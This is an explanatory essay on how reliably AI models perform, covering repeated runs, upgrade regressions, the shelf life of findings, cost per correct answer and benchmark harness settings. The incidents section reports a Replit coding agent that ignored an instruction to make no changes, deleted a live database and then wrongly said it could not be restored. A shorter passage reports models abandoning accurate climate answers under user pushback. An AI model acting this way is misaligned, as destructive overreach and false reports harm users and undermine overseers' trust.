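Even if reliability and accuracy rise together, Rabanser and colleagues argue that developers cannot rely on improving accuracy alone. A model that is always right is always consistent, but current agents are far from that, and two agents with the same accuracy can differ as much as the predictable and erratic models described earlier.

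This is logically correct, but it is less certain how much real agents of equal accuracy differ. The tracker lists two agents with accuracies of 50.3% and 49.9% and outcome consistency of 0.55 and 0.67. Their chances of succeeding on both of two runs are therefore 36% and 40%. That difference is noticeable but not large, and 26 τ-bench tasks are too few to establish it firmly. The four agents with accuracies between 74.6% and 80.0% differ less, with consistency between 0.81 and 0.87.

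In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues concede that if agents were accurate enough, the nature of their failures could become unimportant. They think an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that current agents are on course to reach it. They also concede that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy and still improve quickly. If their trend continued in a straight line, reliability would be perfect in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before.

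How consistent a model needs to be depends on its use. A programmer who reviews each suggestion can tolerate an assistant that is wrong one time in ten, and a writer looking for ideas may want a different answer on every run.

### Task length at two success rates

Longer tasks are harder to complete reliably because there are more chances to fail. If an agent has a 97% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from an error, it will complete a 7-step task about 81% of the time and a 23-step task just under half the time.

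METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would take to do it. For each model, it estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 50% of the time and the shorter length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. If the risk of failure per step were constant, the 80% length would be about a third of the 50% length, whatever the risk. A model with a long 50% length can therefore be a poor choice for unchecked work of that length.

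The 80% length is more useful for such work, but 80% is still far below the standard that Rabanser and colleagues have in mind.

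## Evidence from model upgrades and from systems in use

Repeated runs can also show how particular tasks are affected when one model replaces another. Companies that build on commercial models regularly have to switch because developers retire old versions, with zero to six months' notice according to *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026). They often compare overall scores to decide whether a successor is safe to adopt. A two-point gain could mean that every task became slightly more reliable, or that many improved while almost as many got worse.

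### Three versions of GPT

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) compared three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It used 500 questions from SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, 100 olympiad problems from the hard part of Omni-MATH, and all 300 prompts of IFBench. Each model attempted every item 50 times at medium reasoning effort, which produced 135,000 replies. The requests sent to the three models differed only in the model name.

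Even with 50 runs, an item's success rate varies by chance, so Xu and Wu needed a rule for deciding when it had really changed. They started with Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both models were equally likely to solve the item. For example, if the old model solved an item 40 times out of 50 and the new one 26 times, that probability is about 0.6%.

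With hundreds of items, some gaps like this will appear even if nothing has changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure therefore limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the items it flags. It ranks the items by the probability from Fisher's test, starting with the smallest, and finds the last item whose probability is no more than 5% × rank ÷ number of items. It flags that item and all those before it. If it flags 60 of 300 items, the cut-off is 5% × 60/300 = 1%, so it would flag the drop from 40 to 26.

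A flagged item must also have changed by at least 20 percentage points. A drop from 50 successes in 50 runs to 42 would pass the test for chance but fall short of this minimum. The minimum has little effect in practice, because smaller changes seldom pass the test for chance with only 50 runs. Lowering it to 10 points raises the share of IFBench items counted as changed between GPT-5.5 and Sol only from 20% to 21%.

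To check the whole procedure, Xu and Wu pooled the 100 results for each item, divided them at random between the two models and classified the items again. They did this 1,000 times per comparison, and in at least 95% of the shuffles no item counted as changed. That result was almost guaranteed, because when nothing has changed, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps the chance of flagging even one item to about 5%. It therefore can't show that every change they report is above the noise, as they conclude. When some items have changed, the cut-off is looser, and up to about 5% of the flagged items may be false alarms. That would be about 23 of the 457 changes they found, too few to affect the conclusions.

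Testing one of the models again would have been a more useful check. Xu and Wu tested the models one after another over two weeks, so any change in OpenAI's service during that time would look like a difference between models.

| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in overall score (points) | Items reliably better | Items reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
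| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.4 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

In all nine comparisons, some items got reliably better and others reliably worse. GPT-5.5 scored 7.3 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the olympiad problems but did reliably worse on 6 of the 100. The next upgrade, to Sol, reversed some of the changes. Results changed on 23% of the problems from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and on 24% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but only 15% differed between GPT-5.4 and Sol.

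A company that ran each item once per model would have missed most of the reliable losses. Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 runs at random for each item and model. Over the nine comparisons, these single runs went from right to wrong 175 times, but only 87 of those changes were reliable losses. The single runs missed the other 115 of the 202 reliable losses, and showed ten of those 115 as gains.

The gains also varied by difficulty. From GPT-5.4 to Sol, the SuperGPQA score rose by 8.4 points on questions labelled easy in the benchmark and by 0.1 points on those labelled hard. There were only 140 hard questions, so a real gain of two or three points could have gone undetected. Still, a company with mostly hard questions would have been wrong to expect the overall gain of 3.8 points.

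### A loss that depends on the marking

Sol lost 3.9 points on IFBench under strict marking, almost entirely because more of its replies failed on format alone. Under loose marking, which overlooks such things as formatting symbols, it lost only 0.04 points, so it followed the instructions themselves about as well as before. Out of 15,000 replies, the number that failed only on format rose from 771 to 1,352, while the number that failed under both kinds of marking rose from 4,528 to 4,534.

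An extra line in a reply will break a program that expects an exact format, but a person will probably not notice it. Xu and Wu classified items by their strict marks only, so format may also explain some of the 40 IFBench prompts on which Sol was reliably worse.

The models also wrote different amounts at the same effort setting. On the olympiad problems at medium effort, GPT-5.4 averaged 7,653 tokens per reply and GPT-5.5 averaged 3,705. So the comparisons show what happens when a company switches models without changing any other setting, but not how the models would compare with equal amounts of reasoning.

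Averages can also hide changes in token use. On IFBench, the median number of tokens per request rose by 13% from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but the 95th percentile, which only the longest 5% of requests exceed, rose by 68%. Xu and Wu cite a public statement by OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux that the team looked at average and median usage before Sol's launch and missed cases where usage was much higher.

### Stable benchmarks and unstable ones

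Xu and Wu chose benchmarks with many unstable items, so these figures are not typical of benchmarks in general. They ran each model ten times on 30 items from each of 11 candidate benchmarks, and counted an item as unstable if at least one model solved it between 10% and 90% of the time. In each of the three subject areas, they used the benchmark with the highest share of unstable items, provided that share was at least 35%.

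Omni-MATH hard had 70%, IFBench 57% and SuperGPQA 43%. GPQA Diamond, the most widely used part of GPQA, and IFEval had only 27% each, and MMLU-Pro had 7%. IFEval++, which Dong and colleagues built to expose unreliable instruction-following, had 10%. The estimates are rough because they rest on thirty items, and an item that a model always fails also counts as stable.

In the chosen benchmarks, the share of items that changed reliably in an upgrade was about a third of the share that had been unstable in the screening. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an upgrade would change about 9% of items on GPQA Diamond and 2% on MMLU-Pro. A company whose tasks are mostly easy for the model should expect a share closer to 2%.

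A test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also found few unstable questions in familiar benchmarks. NinjaHawk (2026), in *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, asked the model 2,336 questions from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and mathematics competitions four times each. It got about 93% right on the first attempt, and about 97% either right all four times or wrong all four times. If it had been erratic, with a 93% chance of answering each question correctly, only about 75% would have had the same result all four times. On these benchmarks, Opus 5.5 was much closer to the predictable model than to the erratic one, though four runs will often fail to reveal a question that it gets wrong one time in twenty.

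Some of the unstable questions were faulty. NinjaHawk reviewed 80 questions, nearly all of which Opus 5.5 sometimes got right and sometimes wrong. Eight seemed to have the wrong answer in the key, and about 30 were ambiguous. Some of Xu and Wu's reliable losses on knowledge and mathematics could also come from faulty questions, since a new model may answer based on a different reading of an ambiguous question. Xu and Wu report no audit of their answer keys, so it is hard to say how many of the losses this explains.

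### Changes without a new name

In 2023, researchers at Stanford and Berkeley gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 several hundred prime numbers, such as 17077, and asked whether each was prime. Fortune (2023) reported that the March version answered correctly 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

A test made up entirely of primes can't distinguish a model that checks for factors from one that habitually answers yes. The apparent collapse in mathematical ability could therefore have been a switch from habitually answering yes to habitually answering no, which would produce the same figures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) found no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability. Its behaviour had changed in response to certain prompts, so users needed slightly different prompts to get the same results, and software that relied on the old prompts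 could still fail.

In a different kind of task, Facchini had models from five providers play investors and decide how much money to give each startup. The founders differed only in gender, origin and the university they had attended. When Facchini repeated the test a year later with the same model name, the pattern of bias was significantly different. The study measured bias, not reasoning, but it shows that a test result can go out of date even if the company using the model changes nothing.

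NinjaHawk looked for such a change in Opus 5.5 by asking it the same 78 questions every day for 30 days. Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the last ten. These differences are well within the range of chance, but the test could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more over a ten-day period. In a trial with fewer runs, accuracy did not reliably distinguish Opus 5.5 from its predecessor, Opus 5. The model may still have changed, but a large and lasting decline on this type of question is unlikely.

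### How long published findings last

Many published weaknesses of language models were found in models that few people still use. Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) describes this problem, and *The Shelf Life of LLM findings* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of a paper published in April 2026. The paper concluded that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on some types of exam question, but its only evidence about AI came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

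Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, measured how quickly such findings go out of date. They repeated the original setups of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to effect size against release date and compared the line's value at the end of September 2026 with the effect in the original paper. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained.

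By this standard, 22 of the 50 findings (44%) had expired, 17 (34%) had weakened, eight had persisted and three had grown stronger. Five of the nine findings about reasoning had expired.

Several of the findings resemble the tests described earlier:

- Errors in arithmetic in other number bases had expired. This is a test that changes the problem and keeps the method. In base 9, digits carry at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 makes 63, but the procedure is the one children learn for ordinary addition.
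- Errors in counting letters, as in the question of how many times "r" occurs in "strawberry", had also expired.
- Trouble with instructions given over several turns of a conversation had weakened but not disappeared.
- Two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, still caused some trouble. So did the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned that A is B can't answer when asked what B is.

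The results fit the evidence from altered problems, where effects were large in GSM-Symbolic in 2024 but mostly small in recent models. They also give some reason to doubt any finding on wording or instruction-following based on models from 2024 or early 2025. Queen and Zou found that most of their claims had faded or weakened considerably within 15 months of publication.

An expired finding may still be true of some models, however. The verdicts come from a trend across large and small models, and Queen and Zou note that a finding can expire while the effect remains strong in individual ones. Nor does the effect have to vanish. One of the original studies found that 55% of the references ChatGPT supplied were fabricated, so a rate of 11% would be low enough to count as expired. (Recent models in fact fabricate references only rarely.)

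Repeating the original setups keeps old and new results comparable, but developers have had years to see the tests. The "strawberry" question became a popular joke about language models, and a developer could easily include it in training. Success on it is now weaker evidence of a general ability to count letters than success on a new test would be.

A finding that has expired on one test can also reappear on another. Queen and Zou classify abandoning correct answers under challenge as expired. Two weeks later, IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) reported on research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested gave up accurate answers about climate after users pushed back. Both results could be right, because the average tendency to give in can be small even if every model gives in at some point, especially when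 the user keeps pressing.

Models that act as judges favour their own output more than they did in the original study. A developer that uses its own model to mark open-ended answers may therefore overstate how well that model follows instructions.

### Chatbots asked the same question every day

Benchmark questions seldom resemble what people ask chatbots. Every day for ten weeks, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions on subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. One of their five criteria was consistency, meaning whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

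Asking the same questions every day catches errors that a single test would miss. Ten weeks of daily testing yields 70 answers to each question. If a chatbot had a one-in-ten chance of getting a question wrong each day, independent of other days, a single check would miss the error 90% of the time, but 70 daily checks would almost certainly catch it. If the chance were one in a hundred, 70 checks would still miss the error about half the time.

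The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. They were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, they seem to have presented outdated information as current, or a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere.

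Repeated runs alone would not expose the error if a chatbot gave a Scottish user the English rule every day. A changed answer isn't always a fault, because a policy may have changed overnight. Answers may also change because the chatbot searched the web or the developer updated it, and a tester outside the company can't easily tell these causes from random word choice. Full Fact's results are good evidence that people can get different answers to the same civic question on different days, but a test of 22 chosen questions can't show how often this happens to users in general.

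### Complaints and incidents

Unreliability was the concern raised most often in Anthropic's survey of more than 80,000 people. All of them used Claude, Anthropic's own model, so the survey probably underrepresents people who had given up on such systems. Unreliability can mean an invented fact, an ignored instruction or a different answer on a second attempt, and people can worry about all of these without having experienced any of them recently.

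In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a coding agent from Replit, a programming tools company. Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin later restored it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would keep development databases separate from live ones.

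The case shows that an agent in commercial use could break a plain instruction and do serious damage. The model was only part of the cause, because Replit had given the agent access to the live data. In response, Masad announced a change to that access, which would protect customers even if the model kept making the same mistake.

The reported deletion at Replit can't show how often such failures happen, because nobody outside the company knows how many comparable sessions ended without trouble. One report is compatible with a rate of one in a thousand sessions or one in ten million. An agent that failed in only 0.1% of a million sessions would still fail a thousand times, enough for years of news reports. The number of failures is also uncertain, since customers who lose a test file rarely publicise it.

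For the same reason, incident counts can't be used to rank products. If one agent has 20 reported failures in ten million sessions and another has 5 in one million, the first has four times as many reports but less than half the failure rate. Incidents also can't show that a benchmark score was misleading. That would require comparing the agent's score with its failure rate on the kind of tasks the benchmark is meant to represent.

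Companies that run these agents could supply much of the missing information from their own logs. Even a record without failures would be useful if it included the number of sessions. For example, a company that found no deletions in 3,000 comparable sessions could say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below about one in a thousand.

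## Comparisons that count the cost of reasoning

A developer can raise a model's score without changing the model by using more computation to answer each question. The model can reason for longer, make several attempts, use tools, or answer the same question many times and take a vote. Each method adds to the cost of every question, so two models with the same overall score can cost very different amounts to use.

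### Cost per correct answer

Providers usually charge one price per token for the text a model reads and a higher one for the text it writes, including its reasoning. The cost per attempt is the sum of these charges. Dividing it by the success rate gives the cost per correct answer.

Suppose model A costs $0.02 per attempt and succeeds 60% of the time, while model B costs $0.20 and succeeds 90% of the time. A correct answer costs $0.02/0.6 = $0.033 from A and $0.20/0.9 = $0.222 from B, nearly seven times as much.

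That comparison leaves out the cost of wrong answers. If each unnoticed error costs L dollars, a task costs 0.02 + 0.4L on average with A and 0.20 + 0.1L with B. The two costs are equal when L is 0.18/0.3 = $0.60, and above that B is cheaper. A wrong refund or a bug that takes an hour to find costs far more than that, so B is the better choice for most work that nobody checks.

The cost per correct answer makes most sense when someone notices every error and tries again. A model with probability p of success on each attempt needs 1/p attempts on average, so dividing the cost per attempt by p gives the cost per correct answer. But checking answers usually costs money too. If each check costs v dollars, a correct answer costs (0.02 + v)/0.6 from A and (0.20 + v)/0.9 from B, and B becomes cheaper once v exceeds $0.34. At $30 an hour, that pays for 41 seconds of a person's time, so A's advantage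 depends on having a program do the checking.

### When retries help

The benefit of retries also depends on how A's failures are spread over the tasks. If A has a 60% chance of solving each task on every attempt, allowing up to four attempts and stopping at the first success solves 97% of tasks at an average cost of about $0.032 per task. This is cheaper and more accurate than a single attempt by B. If A always fails the same 40% of tasks, allowing four attempts still solves only 60%, and the average cost rises to $0.044.

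These figures assume a perfect check. Suppose instead that the check passes every right answer but also a share f of the wrong ones, and the erratic A retries until something passes. The share of final answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p)f).

With p = 0.6, A is right more often than B as long as the check passes fewer than one in six wrong answers. If the check passes half of them, A is right only 75% of the time, and more retries can't raise that. When A is predictable, retrying does harm on the tasks it can't solve, because a wrong answer eventually passes the check.

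A company that can't check the answers can ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. On yes-or-no questions, the majority of seven answers from the erratic model A is right 71% of the time and costs $0.14. But on a question that a model gets right only 40% of the time, taking the majority of seven lowers the chance of a correct answer to 29%.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute let six models from OpenAI and Anthropic submit answers to the same task repeatedly. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 points over the first submission when the testers told the model whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they didn't.

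Even the 9.3 points overstate what a user would get, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, as in pass@k. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

Repeated submissions also give a lenient marker more chances to accept a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini marked the answers to Humanity's Last Exam, and most of the gain on that benchmark took about a dozen submissions. If the marker accepted 1% of wrong answers, twelve wrong submissions would have an 11% chance of earning a point.

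### The cost–accuracy frontier

A model is on the cost–accuracy frontier if no other model beats it on both price and accuracy. A and B are both on the frontier. Model C, which costs $0.25 and succeeds 85% of the time, is not, because B is cheaper and more accurate. A model run at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two entries, and either can be on the frontier.

A model D that costs $0.10 per task and succeeds 70% of the time is on the frontier by this definition. But a company that sent a random four-ninths of its tasks to B and the rest to A would pay the same $0.10 on average and succeed 73% of the time. D is therefore worth buying only for a company that can't use both A and B.

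Researchers at Princeton University argued in 2024 that leaderboards for agents should show such curves instead of a single ranking. Their paper *AI Agents That Matter*, also from 2024, criticised how developers tested agents. The group now runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents independently and accounts for cost.

ARC Prize, a foundation that runs the ARC-AGI series of reasoning tests, also plots cost per task against score. Its 2025 results include a small competition entry that scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, for $0.20 a task. Claude Opus 4.5, then the best commercial model, scored 37.6% for $2.20 a task. Each correct answer therefore cost about $0.83 from the competition entry and $5.85 from Opus. A ranking by score alone would have hidden the competition entry's lower cost.

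Rankings by highest score favour models run at their most expensive setting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' general index only at maximum effort. One setting lower, it tied with its rivals at 62, and GPT-6.2 Astra was on the frontier.

### Nineteen ways to mark a mathematics answer

Automated marking is a good test of whether extra reasoning is worth its cost, because a school system might need millions of marks. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) used 900 conversations in which high school students explained their mathematics to an AI assistant at Khan Academy, an education non-profit. Five models judged whether each student had met two or three criteria, for a total of 2,100 judgments. Frohn compared these with the majority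 verdict of three trained people using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

The five models at their various effort settings made 19 configurations. The table shows those on the frontier, followed by two that are not.

| Configuration | Cost per 1,000 judgments | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano, no reasoning | $0.27 | 0.750 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | $0.95 | 0.756 |
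| GPT-5.4 Mini, high effort | $1.85 | 0.763 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high effort | $1.91 | 0.771 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium effort | $2.81 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low effort | $3.88 | 0.794 |
| *GPT-5.4, low effort* | $3.95 | 0.760 |
| *GPT-5.4, high effort* | $6.12 | 0.763 |

Frohn leaves GPT-5.4 Mini at high effort off the frontier, but by the published figures it belongs there, because no cheaper option agreed with people as often. However, it costs almost twice as much as Mini without reasoning for a gain of only 0.007. Gemini 3.1 Pro was significantly more accurate than the other four models, but those four did not differ significantly from one another, so the differences in the middle of the table may be due to chance.

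Higher effort improved accuracy across all the models together, but the improvement was uneven, and no single step up in effort was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-5.4 improved from 0.701 to 0.760 with low effort but made no meaningful further gain with medium or high, although high effort cost 50% more than low. Nano and Mini got worse at low effort before recovering. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly responded to the setting.

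Voting improved agreement less. Combining seven answers from Nano raised its agreement from 0.750 to 0.761 and cost about $1.89 per 1,000 judgments. One answer from Gemini 3 Flash at high effort cost two cents more and reached 0.771. Each model nearly always gave the same answer when asked again, so when it applied a criterion wrongly, it usually did so in all seven answers.

Raising Nano's temperature from 0 to 1 increased its agreement from 0.564 to 0.750 at no extra cost. This was the largest improvement, and no change in reasoning effort made as much difference to any model.

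### One model name, several systems

When a score depends this much on settings, the model's name alone doesn't identify the setup that was tested. *Stop Reporting System-Level AI Reasoning as Individual Model Capability*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, gives the example of GPT-5.5, which scored 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 57.2%. According to the paper, Pro is the same model with tools and several lines of reasoning run in parallel, and leaderboards list both as "GPT-5.5".

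A buyer who saw Pro's 57.2% and paid for the ordinary version would be disappointed. The cause of the 15.8-point gap is unclear because Pro differs from the ordinary version in two ways. If web search supplied most of the gain, a hospital that doesn't let its model use the internet would get little of it.

The paper also reports a pilot audit of 26 leaderboard entries across 11 benchmarks, which found that undisclosed additions of this kind were pervasive. Twenty-six entries are too few to estimate reliably how common the practice is. The paper proposes a minimum reporting standard that puts scores on a common scale of computation.

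Developers also change their evaluation methods between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* says that OpenAI changed how it reported results on AIME, a mathematics competition. It used a vote among 64 answers for o1 and among 8 for o3, and by GPT-5 it had apparently dropped voting and added tools. Comparing the three scores would therefore mix progress in the models with changes in the test. Anthropic has switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs on GPQA, but this matters much less because the number of runs affects the noise in an average, not its expected value.

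### The same model at 70% and 100%

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 can change a lot with the test setup. The benchmark consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. Its scoring compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people need, rather than only counting the share of games solved.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official ARC-AGI-3 test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the test setup. The official program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The program also cut the oldest part of the record of play when it grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long records instead of cutting them, as it does in its own products. On the public games,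 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that it used a standard setup, without any provider's special settings, to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. By September it was publishing results for both the standard setup and an adapted one, called the Provider Adapter. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its private reasoning and summarises long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the cost of the whole run at each level of effort.

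| Effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Only two of these twelve runs are on the frontier, both with the adapted setup. The high-effort run scores 1.3 points more than the maximum-effort run and costs $1,485 more. More reasoning mostly made the runs cheaper, whereas it made GPT-5.4 more expensive to run in Frohn's marking task. This is probably because a model that works out a game sooner makes fewer moves, and every move costs money.

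The setup affected Astra's score more than reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher without reasoning in the adapted setup than at maximum effort in the standard one. It also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, a comparison that spread widely after the launch, because those scores come from different setups. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

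The gap remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes. ARC Prize's *Results* table, which has one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, lists Astra at 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% without naming the setup. Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to another of Mowshowitz's posts, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Astra therefore leads by about 2 points in the table but trails by about 9 on the standard setup.

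ARC Prize says the two setups measure different things, which seems right. The adapted score is more relevant to a company that will run Astra with OpenAI's memory features. The standard score measures how well a model performs with only its own written notes, which matters to a company whose software works with several providers' models and can't rely on any one provider's features. But the 70.3% score is poor evidence of weak reasoning, since the same model played all the games as efficiently as people when it could remember what it had already worked out.

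### Where extra reasoning pays

Extra computation helps most on items that a model sometimes solves. If errors are detectable, a second attempt at an item with success probability p adds p(1 − p) to the chance of solving it. The gain is 25 percentage points when p is 0.5, but only about 5 when p is 0.95 and about 2 when p is 0.02. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about whole benchmarks, where more computation changes little if the tasks are too easy or so hard that the model almost never reaches a solution.

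McFadyen and colleagues compared typical published token budgets with much larger ones. The gains below are averages over six models.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
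| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows aren't directly comparable. The budget for Humanity's Last Exam grew almost eightyfold, while the one for software repairs didn't quite double, so the small gains on the two programming tests partly reflect budgets that were already large. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, and its gains differed greatly between models. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra reasoning failing to help, since a budget more than 600 times as large produced almost no gain.

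These results don't divide neatly into reasoning and recall. Humanity's Last Exam covers expert knowledge in many fields, yet scores on it rose as much as scores in mathematics. This differs considerably from the 2024 finding by Sprague and colleagues that step-by-step answers helped mainly with mathematics and symbols, although the newer test also allowed retries, some with feedback. Extra reasoning seems to help little when the first step is wrong, as Kelly and colleagues found with pictures that a model had misread.

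More reasoning can also lower accuracy. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) gave two open models with 32 billion parameters between 500 and 16,000 tokens for each of 60 AIME problems. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. With 60 problems, a few changed answers would produce such a drop, so the evidence that accuracy levels off is stronger than the evidence that it declines.

### Prices, tokens and capped budgets

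Prices change so often that any cost comparison is out of date within months. Top scores also change. The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2, and Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that this year's winner scored 91.25%.

If a tester publishes token counts along with dated prices, as Frohn did, anyone can recalculate the costs when prices change. At low effort, GPT-5.4 used 1,030 input tokens per judgment at $2.50 per million and 92 output tokens at $15 per million, or $3.95 for 1,000 judgments. If OpenAI halved those prices and nothing else changed, the cost would be $1.98, and GPT-5.4 Mini at high effort would still be cheaper and slightly more accurate. None of GPT-5.4's other settings would reach the frontier either. A price cut that large could, however, change the order of two configurations whose costs are a few cents apart.

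Comparing tokens instead of dollars would avoid the problem of changing prices, but tokens aren't equivalent across models, because models divide text differently and have different prices per token. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Astra used about a third as many tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of coding tasks, at 2.5 times the price per token. The two cost about the same to run, and Astra scored 2 points higher. On the firm's broader index, both scored 61, but Astra cost more because its higher price per token outweighed its saving in tokens. A comparison by tokens would have made Astra look cheaper in both cases.

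Effort settings are no better as a common unit. In Frohn's tests, Gemini 3 Flash wrote an average of 716 tokens of reasoning at medium effort and 417 at high. That average came from only 20 conversations, but repeated samples gave the same pattern.

A more serious objection is that limiting a model's resources can make a capable model look weak. *Proof of Time* (2026), a benchmark in which models judge scientific ideas, varied the number of messages a model could use. With 15 messages, GPT-5.2 scored 17.9%, below the much smaller GPT-5 nano at 21.7%. With 50 messages, GPT-5.2 led 40.1% to 33.9%. At an intermediate limit, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 11 points ahead of its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, but at 50 messages it was 2 points behind.

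A tight limit tends to lower newer models' scores more than older models' scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more often. A low cap therefore understates progress between generations. It can also make a model that ran out of money look less able than it is, because testers often mark unfinished work as wrong, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does with incomplete runs. The same page shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. All twelve of GPT-6 Astra's runs cost more than that, so applying the rule strictly would remove one of the best systems from the chart.

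Removing the cap creates the opposite problem, since few customers will pay for 10 million tokens to answer one question. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a wide range of budgets. A government agency can then look at the highest budgets to see the most a model could do, and a company with two cents to spend on each request can check the scores at the low end.

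## How to design and report a test that shows more than one number

A travel company wants a language model to handle refund requests. It could have a clerk read each draft decision and reject the bad ones, or let the model pay refunds directly. These two uses require different numbers, so the company should choose a use before it picks a benchmark.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also puts this step first in its guidance. It asks evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, and to measure the parts of that ability separately. The choice of metric depends on which errors matter. A firm that uses a model to screen job applicants, for example, may worry most about missing good candidates or about letting weak ones through.

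### Before the first run

The company should choose its subsets in advance and make them large enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap d between two models at the usual 5% threshold, a test needs about

n = 7.84 × v / d²

items, where v is the variance of the item-by-item difference between the models' marks. For two models near 80% whose marks have a correlation of 0.5, v is 0.16. Detecting a 3-point gap then takes about 1,400 items, and a subset of 200 items can reliably detect only gaps of about 8 points.

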